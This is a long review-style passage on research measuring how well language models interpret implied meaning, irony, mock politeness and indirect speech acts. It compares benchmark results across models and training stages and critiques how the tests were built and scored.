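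Hu and colleagues tested seven models, all now long outdated, and 374 people on deceit, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, humour and whether two sentences form a coherent story. The three smallest models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, did no better than chance. One of them had been trained on human feedback, so that training was not enough by itself to make a small model competent. Accuracy was much higher above a billion parameters, and the largest models came close to people on some tasks. But accuracy also differed clearly between two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. The only base model in the study, GPT-2, was also the smallest, and the researchers cautioned that their experiments could not separate the effects of different kinds of training.

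People usually chose the right answer, occasionally the literal one and rarely anything else. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had a similar pattern, with more literal answers. Somewhat smaller models preferred the literal answer, and the smallest chose roughly at random. This suggests that the mid-sized models understood the literal meaning but missed the implied one. A chatbot that made the same error with the house message would read the first sentence as a fact about the aunt and answer the second.

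Two further experiments looked at which clues the models used. When the researchers removed the story and left only the remark, people and the three best models lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by deceit and flouted maxims, and lost less on indirect requests and metaphors. Some indirect requests are so conventional that a listener can recognise them without context, but a listener needs the story to tell that "It is so pleasant here" is ironic.

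The researchers then scrambled the order of the words or sentences in each story, leaving the question and answers intact. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception, so they may have relied partly on which words were present. A model that interpreted the house message this way would respond much the same if the roles were reversed and the user signed whatever the aunt provided.

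A drawback of multiple-choice tests is that recognising a good interpretation is easier than producing one. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested both skills with 200 dialogues from a Chinese sitcom. GPT-4 chose the right interpretation 94% of the time, about the same as the 93.1% that ten people averaged on a sample of 32 questions. The smaller model CausalLM scored 78.5%, and most of the others scored between 20% and 60%. The researchers also had models explain some of the dialogues in their own words, and people rated the explanations. CausalLM's explanations averaged only 2.33 for reasonableness, compared with 4.24 for GPT-4 and 3.17 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen the right interpretation less often than CausalLM.

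The strongest models have since improved on the English tests. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight newer models on nearly all of Hu and colleagues' questions and on the collection from which Ruis and colleagues drew theirs. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5% on Hu and colleagues' questions. It scored 100% on humour, 97% on irony and 98% on flouted maxims, the three tasks on which the older models had done worst. It scored 85.8% on the yes-or-no items from the collection, close to the average for people in Ruis and colleagues' study.

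These figures may overstate its ability, since both sets of questions were public and it may have seen some of them in training. Llama-3.3-70B, an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, still scored only 63% on humour and 65% on irony. People also still outperform models on newer tests such as *DRInQ* (2026), where people averaged 89% and most of the twelve models scored around 60%.

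The prompts in all of these tests indicate that there is something to interpret. The yes-or-no templates include a statement or question about what a reply means, and the multiple-choice questions list the correct interpretation among the answers. A user who sends the house message gives the chatbot no such cue. High scores show that a model can work out an implicature when directed to, but not how often it does so when a user simply asks for help.

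### Open models at each training stage

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked around the companies' secrecy by using models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They compared three versions of each of six models: the base model, the copy after instruction tuning and the copy after preference optimisation. They also included four base models from the Qwen3 series, for a total of 22 models.

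The researchers also built a test, ALTPRAG, around a common question in pragmatics, which is why a speaker said one thing and not another. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The two possible replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke about the speaker's routine. The model has to write a paragraph explaining what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

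OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies and a reference explanation for each reply, based on scenarios from Hu and colleagues' materials and from *PUB* (2024), another collection of pragmatic tests. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,298 pairs and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each pair yielded two test items, one for each reply, for a total of 1,300.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference explanation. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-optimised models usually scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared the answers of two copies of the same model and picked the one that better captured the speaker's intention.

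| Model | Instruction-tuned beats base | Preference-optimised beats instruction-tuned | Preference-optimised beats base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

(The number before "B" gives the size in billions of parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion but uses only 1 billion at a time.)

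The preference-optimised copy won every comparison. The instruction-tuned copy beat the base model in five cases out of six, but with OLMo-2-32B the base model won 57% of the time. Instruction tuning also helped Llama less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. *PUB* reported a similar pattern in older models, where instruction tuning gave small models an advantage that shrank as models grew, until base and tuned versions performed about equally well. Large base models may already interpret replies well enough that instruction tuning adds little. However, one reversal is weak evidence for this, and the way the judge handled bad answers might explain part of the reversal.

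### A judge comparing answers with GPT-4o's

The judge's scores depend on its criteria, so a model can average 6 out of 10 and still misunderstand a good deal. In one item from Yu and colleagues, Callie arrives two hours late for Jason's dinner party, and he says he is glad she could fit them into her busy schedule. She replies, "Well, it's a good thing I'm fashionably late, right?" The base version of OLMo-2-7B interpreted this as gratitude and seems to have confused Callie with Jason. The judge still gave it 5 out of 10 for noticing the light-hearted tone.

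In another item, a teacher remarks that a new student who did badly in her entrance examination is "really sharp". The reply is "I think she will fit right in with some guidance", which, according to the reference, expresses optimism about the student. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote much the same and received 10 points. But the optimism is almost explicit in the reply, so a model could earn full marks without noticing that the teacher was probably being ironic.

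The judge marked incoherent answers as invalid, and the researchers left these out of the averages. This probably raised the scores of base models, which are the most likely to ramble. It could also have helped the base version of OLMo-2-32B, since a comparison counted only if both answers made sense. The researchers gave every model a standard preamble with sample completions, which makes base models behave more like assistants. They describe the test as having no examples, and the preamble contained no solved items from ALTPRAG, but it did show the models what a helpful answer looks like.

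Using GPT-4o's explanations as the standard creates a bias in the other direction. The three researchers threw out items if GPT-4o had explained a reply badly, which made the references more reliable but also removed some of the replies that GPT-4o could not interpret. The remaining items test how closely a model's explanation matches a good one by GPT-4o. If the preference-optimisation data rewarded answers like GPT-4o's, that stage would raise scores even without improving interpretation. Thorough answers may also have scored higher. In one published comparison, the preference-optimised model's winning answer is more than 50% longer than the losing one, and the judge praised it for covering professionalism as well as reassurance.

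The researchers checked the judge against two trained annotators, who rated 150 answers and compared 150 pairs. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.65 to 0.85. Agreement on the pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for base against instruction-tuned models, the comparison that gave the unexpected result. The judge's preferences are clearly not arbitrary, and noise is unlikely to explain the lopsided wins of the preference-optimised copies over base models. But people can also favour full, polished explanations, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule out a shared bias.

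### Why the studies disagree about base models

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, while Yu and colleagues found that base models already had a fair amount of it. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measured success. In the yes-or-no test, a strong general preference for one word can hide what a model knows. A written explanation lets the model say more and earns partial credit, but it has no chance level, so we can't tell how far a score of 6 out of 10 is above guessing.

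Even the older study suggests that base models could do more than their headline scores indicated. GPT-3 rose from 57.7% to 68.7% when given five examples. Ruis and colleagues also discuss PaLM, a large base model from Google, which scored 64.4% without examples and 91.7% with two on a version of the same exchanges that left out ambiguous items. Human participants in their study scored 92.8% on the items that this version shared with their own test. Ruis and colleagues objected that leaving out ambiguous items made the test too easy. This objection is fair, since their participants scored only 71.9% on the omitted items. But a base model that did not understand implicature at all could hardly have reached 91.7%.

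The format of a question can also make a tuned model score below its ability. When Ruis and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 both sentences of a pair, labelled A and B, and asked which was coherent, its accuracy fell from 71% to 59%. Seeing the alternatives side by side should have made the task easier, so the model probably had trouble with the format.

Differences in measurement are only part of the explanation, because newer base models also did better on the yes-or-no test without examples. Yu and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B scored 71.7% and OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3 in the original study, even though OLMo-2-7B is one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Ruis and colleagues had estimated by linear extrapolation that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people. That estimate assumed that larger models would otherwise resemble GPT-3, but pretraining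 has changed a great deal since then. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the exchanges had been public for years by 2025, and the newer models may have seen some of them. The original finding was probably about right for base models of its time tested without examples, but it no longer describes base models in general.

### What size, data and each stage contribute

Larger models interpret implied meaning better when their training is otherwise similar. The cleanest evidence comes from two Llama-3.1 models trained on the same text. Yu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter model won 66% of comparisons with the much smaller one. The Qwen3 base models, which also shared their training text, scored 63.8%, 67.3% and 69.5% on the yes-or-no test at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

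Across models with different training, size is a poor guide to yes-or-no scores, but it did better on the multiple-choice questions in the 2026 comparison by Cao and colleagues:

| Instruction-tuned model | Yes-or-no items | Hu and colleagues' seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.5% | 58.3% |
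| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.9% | 78.3% |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 20 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model on one test and nearly 5 points lower on the other. The three Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size, and a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" could account for some of the yes-or-no results. A model's size or its score on one test is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it can interpret hints.

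The evidence that the amount of training text matters is weaker. Yu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-1.7B averaged 6.48 on ALTPRAG while the larger OLMo-2-7B averaged 6.13, and that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and OLMo-2 on 4 trillion. But on the yes-or-no test, OLMo-2-7B scored four points higher than Qwen3-1.7B and also outscored Qwen3-4B. The two series were also trained on different kinds of text. The results show that something about pretraining has improved since GPT-3, but they don't show that the improvement came from using more text.

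Instruction tuning usually helps, though part of the benefit is that tuned models are better at giving the kind of answer the test expects. The Cohere models provide the best estimate of the remaining benefit. Once examples have made the format clear, tuning still adds about ten points at 52 billion parameters. The result for OLMo-2-32B makes it doubtful that a large modern base model would gain as much.

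Preference optimisation brought the most consistent gains in the open models. According to *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), earlier work had also found it more effective than ordinary training on examples when the data concerned pragmatics. *Understand the Implication* (2025) used both methods to train models on implicatures paired with written reasoning, and found that both can improve accuracy.

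The open models, by contrast, received general training as assistants, and the evidence for its effect comes from one judge's opinion of their written explanations. The sample is also limited, because one organisation, AI2, developed all the copies that had gone through the later training stages. Yu and colleagues reported yes-or-no scores only for base models. Running the same test on the instruction-tuned and preference-optimised copies, with a few examples to show the answer format, would help determine whether those stages improve a model's interpretation or mainly its explanations.

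## Where models still misread speakers whom people understand

The strongest models now do about as well as people on the older public tests of implicature. Newer tests are harder, partly because several use the same sentence in different situations, so a model cannot succeed by learning what the sentence usually conveys. People still do better than models on most of these newer tests, though the size of the gap often depends on how researchers chose the questions and scored the answers.

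Models misread these speakers in three ways. They can take a remark too literally, read more into it than the speaker meant, or keep an interpretation after the speaker has withdrawn it. The first error will make a chatbot miss hints, and the other two will make it suspect honest users.

### Taking a remark literally

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested 12 models on 120 Korean sentences, each placed in two short scenes. For example, a husband says "It's nice outside" when his wife, who is getting ready to go out, asks about the weather. In the other scene, the wife sees him lying on the sofa all weekend and says the same thing to suggest going out. The models chose among four descriptions of what the speaker was doing, such as giving information or making a suggestion. The choices always included the sentence's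 literal and indirect uses.

The 52 South Koreans who took the test averaged 77.6%, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 71.9%. All 12 models date from 2023 or 2024, so their ranking is out of date. The detailed scores are still useful because they show how an average can hide a strong bias towards literal readings.

| | Sentence used literally | Same sentence used indirectly |
|---|---|---|
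| People | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-medium | 87.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 30.6% |

Mistral-medium did 12 points better than people on the literal scenes and 34 points worse on the indirect ones. A model that took every sentence at face value would score 100% on the literal scenes and 0% on the indirect ones, so Mistral-medium's lead on the literal scenes isn't evidence of better understanding. Apart from Opus, the models scored about 32 points lower on average when the speaker was being indirect. If a user sent the house message as a hint, a model that leans toward literal readings would probably miss it.

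Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one scene, a staff member says "It's sold out" to customers queueing outside a restaurant. According to the answer key, this is a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information. The key is more likely to be wrong than all of them. By contrast, 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the models recognised a request when someone pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold."

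Among the indirect remarks, people did worst on requests and suggestions, scoring 72% to Opus's 63%. On remarks that expressed a feeling, such as praising a friend's cooking by calling him a chef, people scored 91% and Opus scored 88%. Koo and colleagues found that requests were hardest to spot when the sentence stated a fact rather than an opinion. The remark about the aunt's signature also states a fact, so people may miss hints like it too.

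### Hostility behind polite words

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra on mock politeness, which is hostile speech in a polite form. The test material comes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on conceiving within a few days. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment suggests that the child may not be his. The Empress understands the hint, but a less perceptive consort takes the remark as sincere praise.

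The test has four tasks. The model picks the speaker's real intent from four options, picks what a particular listener privately concludes, describes every listener's reaction in its own words, and decides whether the remark is genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude. Another model grades the descriptions.

| Model | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | All listeners' reactions | Type of politeness | Overall |
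|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2% | 79.6% | 58.4% | 89.6% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 89.6% | 72.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 53.4% | 77.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 49.5% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 63.2% | 49.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 21 points higher than GPT-5, so findings about models from 2025 can quickly go out of date. But it was still much better at telling mock politeness from genuine politeness than at working out what the speaker meant. One task has three options and the other has four, but the gap is too large for guessing to explain. A chatbot could likewise detect that something was wrong with a message and still misunderstand what the user wanted.

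The leaderboard includes no human scores, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra misreads more of these remarks than an ordinary viewer would. The official answers follow the interpretations of one commentator, who analysed the drama line by line in 47 hours of online video. For about two thirds of the questions, a recap podcast or the original novel supports the same interpretation. When Kang and colleagues showed Gemma-4-31B a short excerpt of the commentary with each question, its accuracy on a separate set rose from 65.7% to 85.2%. It still missed about one question in seven even with the excerpts, so a perfect score may not be realistic.

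The drama is well known, and models may have been trained on discussions of it. Kang and colleagues tested whether this affected the results by renaming the characters in 508 questions while keeping the dialogue and relationships the same. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, which suggests that it had relied partly on information about the characters from its training, which a chatbot would not have about a user's relatives.

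There is also some evidence that models have overtaken people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students. It grouped pragmatic reasoning with three other abilities as social awareness, and reports that the median model scored 26.9% above the best of the three human groups in this category. But it also reports that the median model beat people on only one of the 13 abilities on which both were tested, and that ability, judging whether it is being tested or in real use, belongs to another category. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the study is weak evidence that a typical model now interprets speakers better than people do.

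### Seeing malice in a kind offer

*DRInQ* keeps a question fixed and changes the scene. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to his daughter while she plays a video game, but when a panicked student says it to classmates, it implies that the student hasn't finished. The model reads a scene and chooses which of five comments the speaker is implying. The four wrong comments are plausible in other scenes or with no scene at all, so the model has to use the scene it was given.

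In the paper's results table, people averaged 88% on 400 hard items. OpenAI's o3 was the best of 12 models at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62%. In the introduction, however, GPT-4o is the best model at 76%, and people score 89%. The table is more reliable because it matches the paper's discussion of the results, where o3 beat GPT-4o and most models scored around 60%. The introduction's figures may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment.

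The way the researchers selected the items affects both sides of the comparison:

1. GPT-4o expanded 30 everyday questions into 300, then wrote scenes that would give each question different implied meanings.
2. Five people judged each scene, from a pool of 62. The researchers kept the 819 items on which at least four of the five chose the same comment.
3. From these they picked 400 on which models tended to disagree with people, or on which people disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o had intended.

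The second step guarantees a high human score. If the 88% is the average of the same people who judged the items, it could not have been lower than 80%. The third step pushes the models' scores down. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set, so it must have got nearly all of the remaining 419 items right. The 21-point gap between people and o3 therefore applies to cases chosen for their difficulty, and the gap in ordinary conversation is probably much smaller.

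The hard items still show how models go wrong. In one, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself," apparently treating the sibling's confidence as condescension. According to *DRInQ*, people are reluctant to assume hostility without a clear sign of it, while models often pick a harsher interpretation than the scene supports because of one negative detail.

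Models can also read too much into a remark without assuming malice. In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to go down. People took this as a request to lower the volume, but the model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The model's interpretation fits the scene, but most listeners would not infer that regret from a facial expression.

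A model that reads the house message this way might accuse a nephew who handles his aunt's paperwork of planning to steal her home. Such false accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose again that 100 out of 100,000 people asking about house transfers plan to exploit a relative. Even if a model recognised all 100, misreading just 2% of the honest askers would produce almost 2,000 false accusations, or about 20 for every correct one. *DRInQ* calls the error recurring but gives no rate for it, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 2%. Accused people may also stop explaining their circumstances, which would leave the chatbot with less evidence about everyone.

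*DRInQ* tested instructions not to attribute malice that the context did not support, to ignore incidental details, and to reason about the scene in steps. These helped the small models. GPT-5-nano rose from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, and the instruction to reason in steps produced the largest gains. Larger models hardly changed. A chatbot's developer would have a further reason to be cautious about telling the model to interpret users generously, because this would also benefit the user who really is planning to take the house.

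Training a model to detect hidden hostility may make it read too much hostility into what people say. Kang and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their palace dialogues, then asked the models whether a speaker's feelings matched the words, partly differed from them or were the reverse. One trained version labelled 42 of the 71 partial cases as complete reversals. Complete reversals were also the most common correct answer, so the model may have learned to favour that label when unsure. That habit would cause more errors in ordinary conversation, where far fewer compliments are meant as insults.

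Explaining mock politeness to a model did not help either. When Kang and colleagues put a textbook definition in the prompt, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points in all three models. The definition described mock politeness as an attack in polite wording and listed its signs. This may have led the models to look for attacks where there were none, although the experiment does not establish this.

### Judging an implicature without the conversation

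A model can also choose the right interpretation without using what the speaker said. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in IMPLICATUREX, a test of 271 implicatures. The model reads a remark and a possible interpretation, then says whether the interpretation is true or false.

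The test covers several kinds of implicature. Scalar implicatures are inferences like the one from "some" to "not all". Discourse implicatures link sentences in newspaper articles. One article says that researchers have studied the Fuji apple extensively and that growers now have strains that age as well as the Granny apple, which implies that Fuji apples keep as long as Granny apples. The conversational implicatures come from short exchanges written for earlier tests and from recorded telephone calls. In one call, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which suggests that the family plays golf there.

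For the control, the researchers removed the conversation and asked the model whether the interpretation was true going by its general knowledge.

| Implicatures | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking, no conversation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (46) | 100% | 83% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Discourse (31) | 90% | 84% | 45% | 94% | 71% |
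| Written exchanges (144) | 91% | 81% | 44% | 77% | 88% |
| Telephone calls (50) | 78% | 44% | 20% | 60% | 64% |

On scalar and discourse implicatures, the strongest models matched people or came close. However, Llama got every scalar item right without seeing the remark. One of the interpretations was that some places, but not all, impose heavy taxes, which almost anyone would guess to be true. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the speaker. Llama also scored higher without the conversation than with it on both kinds of conversational implicature, but GPT-5.4 Thinking did use the written exchanges, which raised its score from 44% to 81%.

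The telephone calls were hardest for both people and models. The largest models scored between 42% and 60%, compared with 78% for people. These scores are close to chance for a true-or-false test, but they are difficult to interpret because the correct answer was always "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 100%, and the smallest Qwen 3 model scored 0% on every kind of implicature because it always favoured "false". Some small models also scored higher on the calls than much larger models in the same family. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 78%, the same as people, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 48%. The smaller model was probably more inclined to answer "true", since it is unlikely to be so much better at understanding telephone calls.

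Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues scored people in a way that largely removes this problem. Participants rated the likelihood of each interpretation from 1 to 7. The researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's general tendency to rate high or low, and counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was above the midpoint of the adjusted scale. Half of the items each participant saw included a further remark that cancelled the implicature. Those items lowered the participant's average, so the other items could exceed it more easily. The models received no such adjustment, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far they trail people.

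Some "false" answers to the golf course example are also defensible, since plenty of people live near a golf course and never play. A model that rejects the interpretation may be reading the remark too literally, or it may just require more evidence. A chatbot that judged the house message the same way would miss some hints but wrongly flag fewer honest users.

### Holding on to a withdrawn implicature

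Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then added the cancelling remarks. In one exchange, one person offers to help and another replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, implying that the first person could buy them. The second person then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. A model passes if it gives the implicature a lower probability after this remark than before it.

People passed 92% of the telephone call items. Qwen 3 32B passed 84% when it wrote out reasoning before answering, while GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only 36%. GPT-5.4's low score is partly due to the method. The researchers estimated its probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often it answered "true". If it never answered "true" before the cancellation, the count could not fall and the model failed the item. GPT-5.4 Thinking initially rejected more than half of these implicatures,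 so on many items the count may have had little or no room to fall.

A better comparison considers only the implicatures that a model recognised in the first place. The published scores for the 50 telephone calls imply the following counts:

| | Recognised the implicature | Then lowered its probability | Share lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 21 | 20 | 95% |
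| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 | 52% |

On these counts, only some models have trouble revising. Qwen 3 32B revised about as reliably as people once it had recognised an implicature, and its overall score was low because it recognised so few. Gemma did no better than if its probabilities had moved up or down at random. The numbers are small, though, so a few items either way would noticeably change any one model's result.

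Llama and GPT-5.4 Thinking also did better when the speaker cancelled the implicature explicitly. The researchers replaced the original remarks with ones in which the speaker says they do not mean to imply the thing in question. On all 50 telephone calls, Llama's pass rate rose from 60% to 84%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's from 36% to 50%. Llama could often revise its interpretation after an explicit withdrawal, but it missed many withdrawals that it had to infer.

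In the house example, the honest user adds that the aunt's own solicitor will go through the papers. A model that responds mainly to explicit denials would go on treating that user as a likely thief, because the user has not said "I don't mean to imply that I'm cheating her", which honest people rarely say. The model would ignore a detail that someone might be able to check, and give more weight to a denial that a dishonest user could easily make.

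Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tried follow-up remarks that supported the implicature and irrelevant ones, and concluded that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. On the telephone calls, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer after 96% of the irrelevant remarks but became more confident after only 32% of the supporting ones. These figures use different standards. A model maintained a belief if it kept favouring the same answer, so the smallest Qwen 3 model scored 100% by answering "false" throughout. Strengthening a belief required its probability to rise, which was impossible if the model had already answered "true" ten times out of ten.

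None of these measures shows whether a model revised its estimate by the right amount. A fall from 90% to 89% counts as a success, just as a fall to 10% does. The test also treats every cancelling remark as sincere, which a chatbot cannot safely do.

### Remarks on which people disagree

Researchers can't say that a model has misread a speaker unless they know what the speaker meant, and Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) show in *CEI* how hard that can be to establish. They wrote 300 short scenes that each end in an ambiguous remark, 60 for each of five types: sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection. Three students read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight.

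The best of seven models agreed with the official label 25% of the time. The researchers compare this with 54% for people, which is the share of scenes in which exactly two of the three students chose the same emotion, not an accuracy score. All three agreed on 14% of scenes, and each chose a different emotion on 31%.

A fairer comparison is how often two students who read the same scene chose the same emotion. They did so in only 292 of 900 pairs of judgements, or 32%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.21 out of 1, and for deflection it was 0.06. The models' low scores are therefore closer to human performance than the headline result suggests.

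The models still showed little skill. "Surprise" was the official answer in 23% of scenes, so a program that always gave it would have scored within two points of the best model. Formatting problems account for some of the errors, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it, as happened with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. That model scored 13% overall but about 21% on the answers the software could read.

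Readers can also understand a remark and still disagree about which emotion it expresses. In one scene, a person whose sibling keeps leaving them to cook says that it's fine and that they can make dinner again. One student chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy, perhaps taking the cheerfulness as sarcastic. All three could have heard the same reproach. In 38 of the 94 scenes on which the students split three ways, they still gave similar ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was. A model that chose anger for the cook would not match the label, but it might have understood the complaint.

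In Chun and colleagues' results, the best evidence that the models really fall short comes from sarcasm. The students agreed more on sarcastic remarks than on any other type, yet the models averaged only 15% on them, their lowest score. When a programmer's mistake wipes out most of a team's work for the day and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great", all three students chose sadness. But different students judged each type of remark, so the higher agreement on sarcasm may partly reflect who judged it. The models also chose anger and sadness too often and rarer emotions too seldom. This fits the harsh interpretations in *DRInQ*, although a tendency to pick common labels would look much the same.

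Testing chatbots on messages like the one about the aunt raises the same difficulty. One careful reader might label the user's purpose as exploitation, another as worry and a third as routine paperwork. If the test keeps only the majority label, it will penalise a model for being as uncertain as the readers were. Chun and colleagues released every student's choices, so other researchers can compare a model's answers with the full range of human judgements. In such a comparison for the aunt message, a model that rated exploitation as possible but unlikely would score better than one that ruled it out or treated it as certain.

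## What longer reasoning does to interpretation

The earliest results were mixed on whether models interpret people better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Such reasoning might help because Grice laid out the steps that lead from what a speaker says to what they mean. Ruis and colleagues gave models five worked examples in which the reasoning came before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. On their yes-or-no test, GPT-4 rose from 82.0% with five ordinary examples to 86.5%, level with the human average. The older text-davinci-001 fell from 74.5% to 67.3%, and Cohere's largest tuned model stayed at about 75%.

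In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and gets the reply, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus. With ordinary examples, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six versions of the prompt. When it reasoned first, it got five of the six right. In one of the correct answers, it wrote that the bus exists but may not be dependable.

All of these models are long outdated. The comparison also mixes two changes, because worked examples both show a model how to interpret a reply and make it write more. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Users can often turn this reasoning off or limit its length, so researchers can now test the same model with different amounts of it.

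### Changing only the thinking

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, made this comparison with 40 open models and several that companies offer online. In a typical item, a speaker says, "Some teenagers criticize Guy," and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy." A "yes" is the implied reading and a "no" is the literal one. The sentence alone permits both, so the researchers recorded which reading each model chose and marked neither as wrong. They did the same for "or", which usually suggests "not both".

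Each model answered once with its thinking off and again with natural thinking, where it thinks until it stops on its own or reaches 8,192 tokens. Some models also answered on a budget, where the researchers stopped the thinking after a set number of tokens and made the model answer. Each model's parameters stayed the same throughout. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of implied readings.

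| Model | Comparison | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off to natural | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | thinking off to natural | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | minimal to high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | thinking off to on | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | thinking off to on | +16.9 | +4.4 |

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. Four models moved the other way, five showed no clear change, and one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format. With two words and 40 models, chance would produce only about two apparent shifts towards the literal reading. But the 40 models aren't independent, because more than a third belong to the Qwen family and several others started out as Qwen models.

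The figures for Qwen3-8B in the table come from only about 30 items per word. On a set of 300 items per word, the share of implied readings fell by 37.7 points for both words. For "some" it fell from 38.8% to 1.1%, so the model usually read the word literally even before it started thinking.

The implied answer was always "yes", so a model that became readier to say "no" would have looked more literal. This matters for Qwen3-8B because when Kou and colleagues reworded the question to make "no" the implied answer, thinking raised the model's share of implied readings by 22.7 points. Thinking still made the model more literal in a three-way format without yes-or-no answers, by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or". But that format asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, and the literal answer to that question is logically correct. The size of the effect in Qwen3-8B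 is therefore uncertain.

The evidence for GPT-5 is clearer. When the researchers deleted the speaker's sentence and kept the question, GPT-5 said "yes" more often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. That tendency should have raised its share of implied readings at high effort in the main test, but the share fell.

The same check casts doubt on the gains of some models that moved the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points on "some", but much of that came from answering "yes" more readily, and in the three-way format it became more literal. Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 only in the yes-or-no format, so its gains could have the same cause.

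### Answers forced partway through a trace

Kou and colleagues tested when the reading changes by cutting a model's reasoning trace after 32 tokens, then after 64 and so on, and making the model answer at each point. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B gave the implied reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. That rate rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of the traces, the model gave the implied reading at one or more early cuts and the literal one at the end. In another 31.4%, it gave the literal reading throughout. Qwen3-32B's rate also fell later in the trace, but it did not rise first.

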